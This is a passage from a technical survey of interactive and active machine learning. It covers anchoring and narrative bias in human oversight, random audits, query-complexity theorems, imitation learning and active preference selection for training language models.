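Ghai and colleagues found that seeing the model's reasons as well as its prediction, rather than the prediction alone, improved the answers of people who had done well in a practice round and worsened the answers of those who had done badly. The second group also agreed more often with the model when it was wrong. Ghai and colleagues call this *anchoring*, meaning that the model's prediction pulls the person's judgment towards it. They had expected explanations to help people who knew little about the task. The evidence is weak, with twelve people per group and p-values between 0.03 and 0.10 across many comparisons, and the anchoring did not measurably harm the models within 20 answers. If the effect is real, explained questions are riskiest when the people answering are least able to spot a bad explanation.

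More recent studies found similar effects. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), a study of people who use language models to label text, participants who saw the model's explanations agreed more with its labels, and therefore with each other. Project managers often treat agreement between labellers as a sign of quality, but anchoring can produce it without any gain in accuracy. The study recommends interfaces that make people think before accepting a label. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people searched for good settings with the help of a program that learned from each trial. Explanations improved their results and their trust, but 55.7% of the participants who succeeded never tried a value outside the range the explanation gave.

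The largest of the recent experiments is more reassuring. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, showed 713 people blurred photographs with a box where a classifier had supposedly found a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. They rarely left a wrong box in place, and the timing of the errors, early or late, made little difference. In the first of two experiments, their boxes covered 80% of the face when the classifier's box was right and 69% when it was wrong. That gap could arise without anchoring, since one click on a correct box gave a perfect score, while a wrong box had to be moved by hand. The classifier was fictitious, so the study measured the quality of corrections but not what a learner would gain from them.

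Correcting a system can also distort what people think of it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments in which a simulated system's accuracy stayed constant, but whether people thought it was improving depended on the kind of task. When the task involved objects in images, people who corrected the boxes around them judged the system less accurate than people who only marked its answers right or wrong, and everyone thought it was getting worse. When the task was to adjust a list of words that best indicated a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion, everyone thought the system was getting better.

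Explanations show people features they had not thought to ask about, and none of these results puts that advantage in doubt. In the study by Ghai and colleagues, people who saw only predictions mostly commented on the customer's job. Those who also saw reasons objected to a much wider range of features. One wrote "Too much weight put into being married", and one asked why the model treated being female as evidence against a high income. The moderator in the earlier example could catch her filter's rule about Portuguese posts in the same way, but only if the filter asked her about a Portuguese post.

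### Where the learner never asks

A *blind spot* is a region where the learner is wrong but confident, so it asks no questions there. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, built an artificial example. They scattered 941 blue points over a square and placed 100 red points among them in 25 small clusters. A classifier trained on about ten examples identifies a few of the red clusters and confidently labels everything else blue. It is therefore most uncertain at the edges of the clusters it has already found, so it keeps asking about them. Its answers and explanations there improve. A person who follows the questions sees a learner that is nearly always right, while most of the red clusters remain undiscovered.

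Popordanoska and colleagues call this *narrative bias*. Over time, the person forms a story about the learner from its questions, predictions and explanations, and the story leaves out the places where the learner fails. The researchers measure the bias as the learner's score on the questions it asked minus its score on a separate test set. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and here weights both colours equally, however rare one is. In the experiment with red and blue points, a learner that asked about those it was least sure of averaged 0.52 on the test set across 100 questions, with a bias of 0.34, so a person judging it by its questions would have put its score at about 0.86.

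Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, repeated the test on 15 real data sets. On 12 of them, choosing questions by uncertainty made the learner look worse than it was, because it asked about hard cases. This may partly explain why Simon's teachers underestimated it when it asked questions. When Popordanoska and colleagues added blind spots to the data by reversing the labels in 10 of 100 clusters, the learner looked better than it was. So the questions make a learner look worse than it is when it is uncertain in the areas where it is weak, and better when it is not, and the person cannot tell from the questions which is happening.

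Language models have blind spots of this kind too. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) examined systems that look up documents before answering, and checked whether repeated attempts at the same question disagreed. There was no disagreement for 8% of the wrong answers on medical questions, and for 55% on questions that require facts from several articles. A learner that asked for help only when its attempts disagreed would never have asked about those. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested questions that depend on a definition the model has not been given. When a wrong answer and a right answer were compared at random, the model's uncertainty was higher for the wrong one only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

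When a model trains only on flagged errors, the people overseeing it can lose sight of how often it is wrong. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had a small language model solve school mathematics problems while a second model checked its solutions without seeing the correct answers. Whenever the checker rejected a solution, the small model trained on a replacement. The checker judged about 3% of the delivered answers wrong in each round, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32% because the training was making the small model worse. It was the checker, not the learner, that failed to recognize these errors, and the figures come from a single training run, though the gap is too large to be an accident of that run. The same checker missed a larger share of errors from better learners, accepting 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model tested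 and 55% of those from a model 28 times as large.

### Showing the whole model and letting the person choose

Adding explanations to the learner's questions cannot remove narrative bias, because the learner still decides which cases to explain. Popordanoska and colleagues therefore let the person choose the examples, a method they call *explanatory guided learning*. After each round of training, the program summarises the whole model as a short list of rules. The person looks for a wrong rule and supplies an example that contradicts it, and the learner retrains. One rule from a medical data set predicted that hepatitis patients would die if they were between about 39 and 48 years old and a certain blood value was above 73. A doctor can judge such a rule without waiting for the learner to ask about such a patient.

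On the red and blue points, this raised the average score from 0.52 to 0.70. The advantage was smaller on the 15 real data sets with added blind spots. Guided learning with rules had the best or joint best score on seven of these. On the other eight it usually trailed by one or two hundredths, though it did clearly worse on one of them. All the supervisors were simulated. The standard one picked the worst rule about 90% of the time, and less attentive versions did nearly as well on the three data sets where the researchers tried them.

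Popordanoska and colleagues also report that their method has by far the lowest narrative bias, but this result follows almost automatically from the setup. The simulated supervisor chooses examples the learner gets wrong for as long as it can find any, so the learner scores about zero on them, and the bias is roughly minus its true score (−0.69 on the red and blue points). Someone who judged the learner by those examples alone would think it useless. Some of the figures for the other methods on the altered data exceed 10, which is impossible for a difference between two F1 scores, so only their direction is informative. The simulations do not test whether the rules give real people an accurate picture of the model.

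A person can check ten rules but not ten thousand, and a shorter summary matches the model less closely. Popordanoska and colleagues bound the resulting error. Let ρ be the largest share of cases on which any model the learner might produce disagrees with its own summary. Suppose the person corrects the learner until its summary matches the summary of the right answers. The learner can still differ from its summary on a share ρ of cases, and the right answers can differ from theirs on another ρ, so the learner may be wrong on up to 2ρ. If summaries are off by at most 5%, up to 10% of cases can be wrong without the summary showing it. In the experiments, the summaries had between 5 and 30 rules, and their F1 agreement with the model usually stayed above 0.8, which leaves room for many hidden errors.

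Even a very faithful summary can omit the fault that matters. Suppose that 2% of posts on the moderator's website are in Portuguese and that severity scores are evenly spread. The filter adds 100 points to Portuguese posts, so it wrongly removes those with original scores from 600 to 699, or about 0.2% of all posts. The summary "remove posts that score 700 or more" matches the filter 99.8% of the time and does not mention language. A program that looks for the shortest accurate summary would probably choose it. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest letting people zoom in on parts of the model they find suspicious, but this helps only if something has already made them suspicious.

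### Questions the learner did not choose

A learner can address blind spots by reserving some questions for cases it did not choose. Some can be *random audit questions*, drawn from the cases the system will meet in use, and the person can choose others. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a condition under which the probability of meeting a kind of failure that testing has not yet uncovered eventually falls to zero. The condition is that P(x)/Q(x) never exceeds some fixed number B, where P(x) is how often a case x comes up in real use and Q(x) is how often the tester picks it. Random audits satisfy this condition because, if one question in ten is an audit, every case has at least a tenth of its natural chance of selection, so B is 10. If the filter chooses every question itself, it never picks a Portuguese post, so Q(x)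 is zero for those posts and no B is large enough.

To have a 95% chance of finding one of the filter's Portuguese mistakes, the moderator would have to label about 1,500 random posts, compared with the ten answers that fixed the cut-off. If one question in ten were a random audit, she would answer about 15,000 questions in all. Audits are much better at measuring the overall error rate. If the moderator labels 300 random posts and the finished filter is right about all of them, she can be 95% confident that it errs on fewer than 1% of posts. She could not get that assurance from any number of questions that the filter chose itself. However, an audit of that size could easily miss the fault in this example, which affects 0.2% of posts but is unfair to every Portuguese speaker on the site.

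Audits also reduce clarity, because they usually concern something the learner has already settled. Unless the interface marks them as audits, they will mislead the person much as Simon's pointless requests did, and they will obscure what revealing questions were meant to show.

A person who suspects the right problem can find it with far fewer examples. If the moderator asked for Portuguese posts only, about 30 would give her the same 95% chance. But people who can't see what the learner has already learned tend to choose examples that repeat it. On the red and blue points, simulated supervisors who alternated between the two colours brought the learner to 0.47, below the 0.52 it reached by choosing its own questions. Showing them the rules fixed this, but it meant reading and checking a new list after each round. To spread out that effort, Popordanoska and colleagues propose letting the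 learner ask most of the questions and switching to the summary at intervals, on request, or when answers stop changing the model. They did not test this combination.

*Are Good Explainers Secretly Human-in-the-Loop Active Learners?* (Nguyen and Ghose, 2023) simulated a related method on short reviews. In each round, a program drew up to 200 reviews at random and looked for pairs that the classifier had labelled differently for similar reasons. It then fetched 200 more reviews like those for labelling, as an engineer with a hunch might. The classifier learned faster this way than with standard active learning. Standard active learning did not clearly beat random selection, so random audit questions would have slowed the learner very little on that data set.

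## Mathematical results on how many answers a learner needs

Whether choosing questions beats picking them at random depends on the kind of rule the learner has to find. For simple kinds of rule, mathematicians can calculate the *query complexity*, the number of answers a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy, and compare it with the number of random labels needed for the same accuracy.

### Asking about one case or about the whole rule

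Much of this work goes back to a model that the computer scientist Dana Angluin published in the 1980s. As *Complexity of Equivalence and Learning for Multiplicity Tree Automata* (2014) describes it, the learner can make two kinds of query about an unknown rule. In a *membership query*, which is the same as an ordinary label query, the learner presents one case and asks how the rule classifies it. In an *equivalence query*, the learner asks whether its whole current hypothesis is right. If the hypothesis is wrong, the answerer must supply a counterexample, a case that the hypothesis and the rule classify differently. The learner has finished when the answerer confirms that the hypothesis is right.

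To answer a membership query, a person judges a single case. To answer an equivalence query, they must understand the entire hypothesis and either point out a mistake or confirm that there is none. The rule lists that Popordanoska and colleagues gave their simulated supervisors were a rough version of an equivalence query. Answering one is more work, but the person sees everything the learner would do and can correct errors even where the learner is confident. A moderator who could answer equivalence queries perfectly would catch the filter's rule about Portuguese posts.

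The two kinds of query work well together. Suppose a filter sees 20 yes/no features of each post, and the site's owners have three reasons for removal, each a combination of features that must all be present. The filter first proposes removing nothing, and the moderator replies with a post that should be removed, which contains a threat, a name, a link and capital letters. The filter then asks about the same post, leaving out one feature at a time. She would still remove it without the link or the capitals, but not without the name or the threat, so the filter adds "threat and name" to its hypothesis and submits it again. Each counterexample reveals one reason after at most 20 membership queries. Three reasons therefore take at most 60 membership queries and four equivalence queries, the last of which gets a yes. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning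 Theory* (2025) credits this method to Angluin, who adapted it from an earlier algorithm. It also describes how she used both kinds of query to learn finite automata, simple machines that accept or reject strings of symbols.

No person can certify that a large model is right about everything, but random examples can replace equivalence queries if the learner may make a few errors. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) states that any kind of rule a learner can efficiently identify with membership and equivalence queries, it can also learn approximately with membership queries and random labelled examples. The learner checks its hypothesis against the random examples and uses the first disagreement as its counterexample. Checking up to about 440 random posts in each of the filter's four rounds would keep the risk of accepting a hypothesis with more than 1% error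 below 5%. These posts also serve as random audit questions, and they can easily miss an error as rare as the one about Portuguese posts.

The number of answers a learner needs also depends heavily on which counterexamples it receives. Suppose a filter looking for a cut-off between 1 and 1,024 always proposes the lowest one still possible, starting with the one that removes every post. If the moderator replies with the most severe post she would keep, the filter's next proposal is correct, whereas the mildest post on the site rules out only one candidate. Angluin's guarantees hold even for the least helpful counterexamples. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) studies less adversarial counterexamples and allows learning to stop before the hypothesis is perfect, which is closer to how people correct systems.

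### Why a cut-off is cheap and a band is not

A one-dimensional cut-off shows how many labels a learner can save by choosing which posts to ask about. Suppose the filter may be wrong about a share ε of posts. A passive filter could set its cut-off at the mildest post that a moderator labelled "remove", and would then be wrong about the posts between the true cut-off and that one. Their share exceeds ε only if none of the n labelled posts fell in the band of share ε just above the true cut-off, which happens with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about e^(−εn). Reducing this probability below 5% takes about 3/ε labels.

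An active filter asks about the middle of the remaining range. After k answers, that range contains a share 2^(−k) of posts, so log₂(1/ε) answers are enough to reach an error of ε. An error of 1% takes 7 chosen labels instead of 300 random ones, and an error of 0.01% takes 14 instead of 30,000. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) uses this as its standard example of an exponential saving. The learner needs to know how posts are spread along the scale, which it can find out from unlabelled posts.

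A learner gains little by choosing its questions if the rule is a narrow band. For example, the posts in a spam campaign might all receive the same severity score, one of 1,024, and the filter must remove those posts and nothing else. A question about any score separates one hypothesis from the other 1,023. The answer is nearly always "keep", which rules out only one hypothesis, so the information gain is just 0.011 bits. In the worst case the filter needs 1,023 answers. More generally, a band that contains a share ε of posts could be in any of about 1/ε places, so the learner needs about 1/ε answers, hardly fewer than if it asked about random posts. Wang and Dughmi show that this remains true even when the learner can compose its own examples.

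The filter uses nearly all of its questions to find the band. If the band contains 1% of posts, the filter may need 100 questions, spaced evenly along the scale, to find one post inside it. Another 14 questions, seven for each edge, then locate both edges to within 0.01% of posts. If a moderator pointed to a single post from the campaign, the filter would not need the first 100. Blind spots take many questions to find for the same reason, and one example from a person who has noticed the error can replace a long series of them.

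*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014), by Hanneke and Yang, distinguishes these two situations by a quantity called the *star number*. It is the size of the largest set of points for which one hypothesis can be matched, for each point, with another that differs from it on that point and agrees with it on the rest of the set. For cut-offs the star number is 2, because only the labels of the nearest points on either side of the cut-off can change alone. For bands it is infinite. Without noise, a learner that picks from a pool of examples needs about log(1/ε) answers if the star number is finite. If it is infinite, then for some arrangement of the data the learner needs a number of answers at least proportional to 1/ε.

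Even straight-line boundaries on a plane have an infinite star number because, however many points lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest. Wang and Dughmi show that a learner again needs only about log(1/ε) answers if it can ask about invented points off the circle. But people may not be able to label invented examples, as happened with the failed handwriting recogniser.

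Halving also assumes that each answer arrives before the learner picks the next question, whereas people often prefer to answer in batches. If all the questions about the 1,024 cut-offs must go out at once, the moderator has to label 1,023 posts. Two rounds of 31 posts are enough, because each round divides the remaining range into 32 parts. Five rounds of three posts need 15 answers, five more than asking one at a time. *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (2026) proves that the same pattern holds for categories shaped like boxes in several dimensions. A person can therefore answer in a few batches and keep most of the saving from adaptive questions.

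### When no available rule fits every answer

Moderators make mistakes, and severity alone does not determine every decision, so no cut-off will match all of a moderator's answers. Let ν be the error rate of the best hypothesis, which here is the cut-off that disagrees with the answers on the smallest share of cases. The learner now aims for an error rate of at most ν + ε.

*A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) describes a learner that gives each hypothesis a weight and multiplies that weight by about 0.82 whenever an answer contradicts the hypothesis. A learner that discarded every contradicted hypothesis would soon discard the best one. Price and Zhou's learner also chooses its questions at random from many informative cases, because if it always asked about the most informative one, a wrong answer there could mislead it every time.

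Noise in the moderator's decisions increases the number of answers a learner needs. The simplest example is a learner with only two rules left to choose between. Suppose the rules disagree about 11% of posts and are both always right about the rest. On the contested posts, the better rule matches the moderator's decisions 6 times in 11 and the other rule 5 times in 11, so their overall error rates are 5% and 6%. A learner that asks only about contested posts and chooses the rule that matches more of the answers needs about 325 answers to pick the better rule with 95% confidence. A passive learner needs about 2,950, because only 11% of random posts are contested and the others don't help it choose.

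This pattern is general. When two rules have error rates near ν that differ by ε, they can disagree on a share of about 2ν of the cases, and finding the better rule by asking about those cases takes a number of answers proportional to ν²/ε². With labels on randomly chosen cases, the number is proportional to ν/ε². Price and Zhou cite a proof that every active learner needs at least about d·ν²/ε² answers, where d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the available rules can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for cut-offs and 2 for bands.

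The learner in this example knew which posts were contested. With thousands of nearly equal rules, each pair may disagree about different posts, and together the contested posts may cover the whole site. The *disagreement coefficient*, θ, measures how widely the contested posts spread. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) gives the standard definition, which starts with all the hypotheses that differ from the best one on at most a share r of cases. The share of cases on which at least two of these hypotheses disagree is then divided by r, and θ is the largest value of this ratio for any r above ε.

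For cut-offs, the hypotheses within r of the best one lie at most r above or below it, so they disagree only within a stretch containing a share 2r of the posts, and θ is 2. For bands, if the best hypothesis removes nothing, every band containing a share r or less of the posts is within r of it. Together these bands cover every post, so the ratio is 1/r and θ reaches 1/ε. According to *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023), θ can never be larger than 1/ε, and for flat boundaries among points spread evenly over a sphere it grows only with the square root of the number of dimensions.

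The coefficient matters because a common type of learner goes through random unlabelled cases and asks about one only if its remaining hypotheses disagree on it. Without noise, once those hypotheses all have error below r, the learner needs to see about d/r more cases to halve that error, and it asks about at most a share θr of them. Each halving therefore takes about θd answers. This is a small number if θ is 2, but if θ is 1/ε, the learner may ask about nearly every case it sees.

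### Hanneke's theorem

Until 2025, every general bound for active learning with noise included θ or a similar quantity in its *leading term*, the part that dominates as ε shrinks while ν stays fixed. The table gives the leading terms for ν = 5% and ε = 1%, divided by d and leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Kind of learning | Leading term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | ν/ε² | 500 |
| Active, earlier bound, cut-offs (θ = 2) | θν²/ε² | 50 |
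| Active, earlier bound, bands (θ = 100) | θν²/ε² | 2,500 |
| Active, Hanneke's bound, any class | ν²/ε² | 25 |

The earlier bound improves on passive learning only if θ is below 1/ν, which is 20 here. For bands, it is five times the passive figure. Nobody had proved that active learners did better than passive ones on bands, but the larger bound does not mean that they did worse.

Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (2025) removed the extra factor for every class of hypotheses. The leading term is always smaller than passive learning's by a factor proportional to ν, which means about one twentieth as many answers when ν is 5%. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) establishes, up to constants, how many random labels passive learning needs at each value of ν. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026), which Hanneke wrote with two colleagues,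 describes his 2025 method as adaptively isolating the regions where the answers vary most. In the example with two rules, that region is the contested 11%.

The theorem doesn't settle how much a learner saves at the accuracies people would want in practice. Its leading term is zero when ν is zero, but bands need about 1/ε answers even without noise, so the lower-order terms must account for those answers. At ε = 1%, that is about 100 answers, four times the leading term. Passive learning needs a similar number of extra answers, which brings its total to about 600. The learner that asks questions needs about 125, roughly a fifth as many. At ε = 0.1%, the totals are about 51,000 and 3,500, so it needs about a fifteenth as many. These calculations assume that the lower-order terms are as small as the noise-free case allows, and the missing constants could change all the totals. The saving also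 shrinks as answers become noisier. If the best rule disagrees with people 30% of the time, as it might when they judge writing, the factor is 0.3 instead of 0.05.

Asking mostly about contested cases also makes a learner look worse than it is, as Popordanoska and colleagues found on most of their real data sets. In the two-rule example, even the better rule, which is wrong about only 5% of all posts, disagrees with the moderator on 45% of the posts the learner asks about.

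### The difficulty of choosing the best question

The bounds so far cover how many answers a learner needs, but the learner also has to work out which questions to ask. Price and Zhou give an example in which methods based on disagreement choose questions badly. Suppose there are 1,024 numbered hypotheses, and the learner can ask 1,024 questions of the form "is it number 317?" and ten about the binary digits of the number. The ten digit questions are enough to identify the hypothesis. But for each of the 1,034 questions, some pair of hypotheses disagrees on the answer, so a learner that checks only for disagreement treats all the questions alike. If it picks at random, it will take about 94 questions on average to reach the first one about a digit.

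A *greedy* learner, which always asks the question that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly, would start with the digits. Price and Zhou cite a guarantee that, without noise, this learner needs at most about m times the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, where m is the number of answers the best possible strategy needs. They prove a similar guarantee for their own method with noise, provided that ε is at least a constant multiple of ν.

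They also show that no efficient program can do much better in general unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Each question can rule out a certain set of wrong hypotheses, so finding the shortest list of questions that rules them all out is like covering a floor with as few irregular tiles as possible. That problem is known to be hard to solve, even approximately. Query by committee, which looks for roughly even splits, is therefore a reasonable method as well as a convenient one. An odd question doesn't necessarily mean the learner is confused or faulty, because even a well-designed learner will sometimes ask questions that a perfect strategy would avoid.

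### Richer questions and noisy answers

A different kind of question can help when choosing label queries more carefully cannot. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (2024) studies *region queries*, which ask whether every example in a set has a given label. To find the spam campaign, the filter could ask, "Would you keep every post with a score from 1 to 512?" Either answer rules out half the hypotheses, so the filter needs ten questions instead of 1,023. The paper's main result is that a learner that asks fewer questions may need to ask about more complicated sets.

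But noise quickly makes such questions useless. If the moderator disagrees with the best rule on 5% of posts, independently, the chance that she would keep all 14 of a set of posts that the rule would keep is only 49%. For 512 posts, the chance is practically zero, so the filter learns nothing from a "no". *Active classification with few queries under misspecification* instead asks whether a statistic exceeds a threshold, such as whether she would remove more than a tenth of the posts in a set. If every label has a limited chance of being wrong, the number of these questions needed grows only as a power of log(1/ε). If the errors can fall anywhere, however, the filter again needs about 1/ε questions, even when the rule picks out a single example.

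### Preference comparisons

In RLHF, designers must similarly decide which pairs of responses to show people. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) prove what they describe as the first guarantee for this setting that depends on the particular set of pairs. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. In their model, the difference in reward between two responses is a weighted sum of known features, and people choose according to the standard RLHF formula. The learner must predict the preferred response in every pair.

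Many earlier methods ask about the pair whose reward difference they have estimated least precisely. Zhao and Jun argue that this wastes answers. Suppose the learner estimates the difference for one pair at 3, give or take 2, and for another at 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but the difference is certainly positive, so the preferred response is already clear. The second difference could be positive or negative. Their simpler method subtracts the size of each estimate from its margin of error and asks about the pair with the highest result. Here the results are −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so it asks about the second.

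In one case they work out the saving exactly, apart from constants and logarithms. There are d pairs, each testing a separate feature. The reward difference is 1 in every pair but one, where it is a small number ε. A method that makes every estimate equally precise needs about d/ε² answers, because it measures every pair as precisely as the near-tie requires. The new method needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is about 200 answers instead of 10,000. Their general guarantee covers a more elaborate method. The guarantee's leading term is within a factor of 1.2 of the theoretical minimum if no reward difference exceeds 2, but only within a factor of 19 if differences can reach 5.

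These proofs rest on assumptions that real people may not meet. The more elaborate method repeats every question from its main phase, because the formula for its margin of error is not valid when questions depend on earlier answers. The proof treats each second answer as independent of the first, though someone who remembered the pair would probably repeat their choice. The target may also be too strict. With a reward difference of 0.1, people prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time, so the learner uses half of its 200 answers on a choice that hardly matters to anyone, and the person has to judge many near-ties. Zhao and Jun leave open how the accuracy of a reward model affects the language model trained on it.

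### Copying a task or asking along the way

Interaction helps in a different way when a task has many steps. The simplest way to learn such a task is *behaviour cloning*, in which the learner copies recorded demonstrations. Suppose the learner has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step in situations the demonstrations cover. One mistake may put it in a situation they don't cover, and in the worst case it then gets every later step wrong.

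Let ε now be the chance of a mistake at each step, and T the number of steps. A first mistake at the first step can make all T steps wrong, and one at the second step can make T − 1 steps wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or about εT²/2. If ε is 0.001 and the learner never recovers from a mistake, it gets about 5 steps wrong per run on a task of 100 steps and about 19 on a task of 200 steps, nearly four times as many.

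*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which avoids this. The learner attempts the task, and an expert says what they would have done in the situations it reached. The learner adds these answers to its data, retrains and tries again, so it learns what to do after its own mistakes. If its error rate ε in the situations it actually reaches falls to 0.1%, the expected number of wrong steps in a task of T steps is εT, or 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.2 for 200. Reaching that error rate may take many answers, because those situations are more varied than the ones in the demonstrations.

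The advantage of asking over copying depends on whether the expert could recover from a mistake. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) compares the guarantees for DAgger and copying using μ, the largest loss a single mistake can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For the same number of expert runs, the bound on DAgger's shortfall is μ/T times the bound for copying, where T is the number of steps. With 100 steps and μ = 5, copying needs 20 times as many expert runs for the same guarantee. But an expert's advice can't help a robot that has already fallen off a cliff. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no amount of asking improves on copying. When mistakes can't be undone, the learner needs to ask before it acts.

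Copying does not always scale so badly either. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that, with a suitable training objective, longer tasks need not require more demonstrations if the total reward at stake stays within a fixed range and the expert's behaviour does not become harder to learn. Scaling with the square of the task's length is therefore possible but not something designers should assume.

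DAgger also helps with oversight by showing the expert the situations the learner will get into without help, since its questions come from the learner's own runs. If the expert reviews all of these situations, or a random sample, the share of actions they correct estimates the learner's current error rate. Answering these questions is harder than demonstrating, though, because the expert has to say how they would get out of trouble they might never have got into.

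### Minutes, and what the person learns

*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) measures active learning by the number of times the learner queries the source of labels, and most of these theorems use the same measure. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (2025) adds the computer's running time but not the person's. It counts checking a whole hypothesis for errors as one query, the same as labelling one example. Counting queries this way can be very misleading. The spam campaign example uses only ten region queries, but if the site has one post at each score and the moderator reads every post in each set, she reads 512, then 256, and so on down to one, for a total of 1,023 posts. She might have had to label the same number one by one. The theorems about noise also assume that her error rate stays the same however long she has been answering and however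 many near-ties she has seen. Only experiments can measure how much time a learner's questions save.

The theorems also do not measure what the person learns about the learner. Two filters can each find the right cut-off among 1,024 in ten answers, one by halving the range and the other by asking for the cut-off's binary digits, starting with the last. After three answers, both have 128 candidates left. The first filter's candidates are all next to each other, so an onlooker can place its cut-off within an eighth of the scale. The second filter's candidates are eight points apart across the whole scale, so the onlooker has almost no idea which posts it will remove.

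## Experiments on human effort and learner accuracy

In most experiments that count how many answers a learner needs, a program answers the questions. The most important comparison in these experiments is with choosing questions at random, which requires no estimate of uncertainty. A method saves effort only if it needs fewer answers than random selection does.

### Choosing responses for a language model to judge

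*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of choosing which responses to compare when training language models. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 different language models write a response. A committee of small neural networks predicts how good each response is, and the spread of the predictions measures the learner's uncertainty. The learner then picks two responses. A large language model, rather than a person, scores each one from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average counts as the better one. The committee retrains on each batch of results before the learner picks more pairs.

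To measure the value of the resulting comparisons, Melikidze and colleagues used them to train a language model and a new reward model. They trained the language model by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts the model towards the preferred responses without a separate reward model. The table shows how much each model improved on standard tests scored from 0 to 1. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

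| Responses the learner picks | Responses judged per prompt | Gain, language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| The pair it is least sure about | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two that are both likely to be the best | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One likely to be good and one likely to be bad | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
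| The best and the worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| A large model's response and a small model's | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The classic strategy in active learning is to ask people about the pairs the learner is least certain of. This produced a worse language model than random selection did and made no clear difference to the reward model. The successful methods selected pairs for a gap in quality between the two responses. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen this way, the language model did better than with 60,000 random pairs. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the results of training on the full set without active selection.

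The method in the last row needs no judge because it always assumes that the large model's response is better. It still trained the language model at least as well as any other method. Much of the benefit under DPO therefore came from the contrast between a good response and a bad one, and the judge's verdicts added little. Verdicts mattered more for the reward model, where this method did much worse than random selection. It also did badly with two alternatives to DPO. Random selection did well with those alternatives, but only with large amounts of data.

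Questions like these would save people work but wouldn't show them much about the learner. The learner picks a pair because it already predicts that one response is much better, so its choice is a poor indication of where it is uncertain. The saving in human work also doesn't account for computing, since all 30 models had to respond to every prompt. About half of the language model's improvement came from a single test, which another language model judges.

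*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reached a much less favourable result for online DPO, in which the model writes new responses for comparison as it trains. The learner chose prompts by its uncertainty and then filtered pairs by their predicted difference in reward, but this gave little or no benefit over random selection. According to the paper, a well-trained model's own responses already supply rich material, so a clever selection rule adds little. That may be why the two studies differ, since a pool from 30 models of very different sizes contains more pairs worth seeking out. The negative result covers one active strategy and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so it does not rule out better strategies or gains for larger models. Zhao and Jun, whose method skips pairs with an obvious winner, report consistent improvements over earlier methods on real preference data, both in the accuracy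 of the reward model and in picking the best of several responses.

### Paying for an answer only when the learner is unsure

A learner can also use an automatic judgment that takes little compute in most cases and request a better one when it is uncertain. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model that compares two responses and estimates how unfamiliar the pair is. It sends unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a larger model that reasons at length before it answers. On a benchmark of 2,985 pairs, the reward model alone picked the better response 87.3% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 alone 92.3%. Sending DeepSeek-R1 the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs raised accuracy to 91.6%, compared with 89.1% when the same number of pairs was chosen at random.

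Sending the most uncertain 9% of pairs to the judge, DeepSeek-R1, gave as much accuracy as sending a random 42.5%. Excluding the reward model's running time, DeepSeek-R1 took 3% to 70% longer on uncertain pairs than on the same number of random ones, depending on the benchmark and how many pairs it judged. Choosing pairs by uncertainty still gave more accuracy per minute than choosing them at random.

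A reward model may be unsure about a pair because it has seen nothing like it before, or because people disagree about it. Xu and colleagues deliberately ignored the second kind of uncertainty, since a stronger judge can help with an unfamiliar pair but has little to add when people are split. Their reward model did not retrain on the judge's answers, so the results show the value of choosing which pairs to send to the judge, but not how much a learner gains from the answers. When the researchers used the combined judgments to train a language model, choosing by uncertainty usually beat choosing at random, but by small margins. On one test the model won 29.8% of comparisons, against 28.5% with random choice and 28.1% with no help from the judge.

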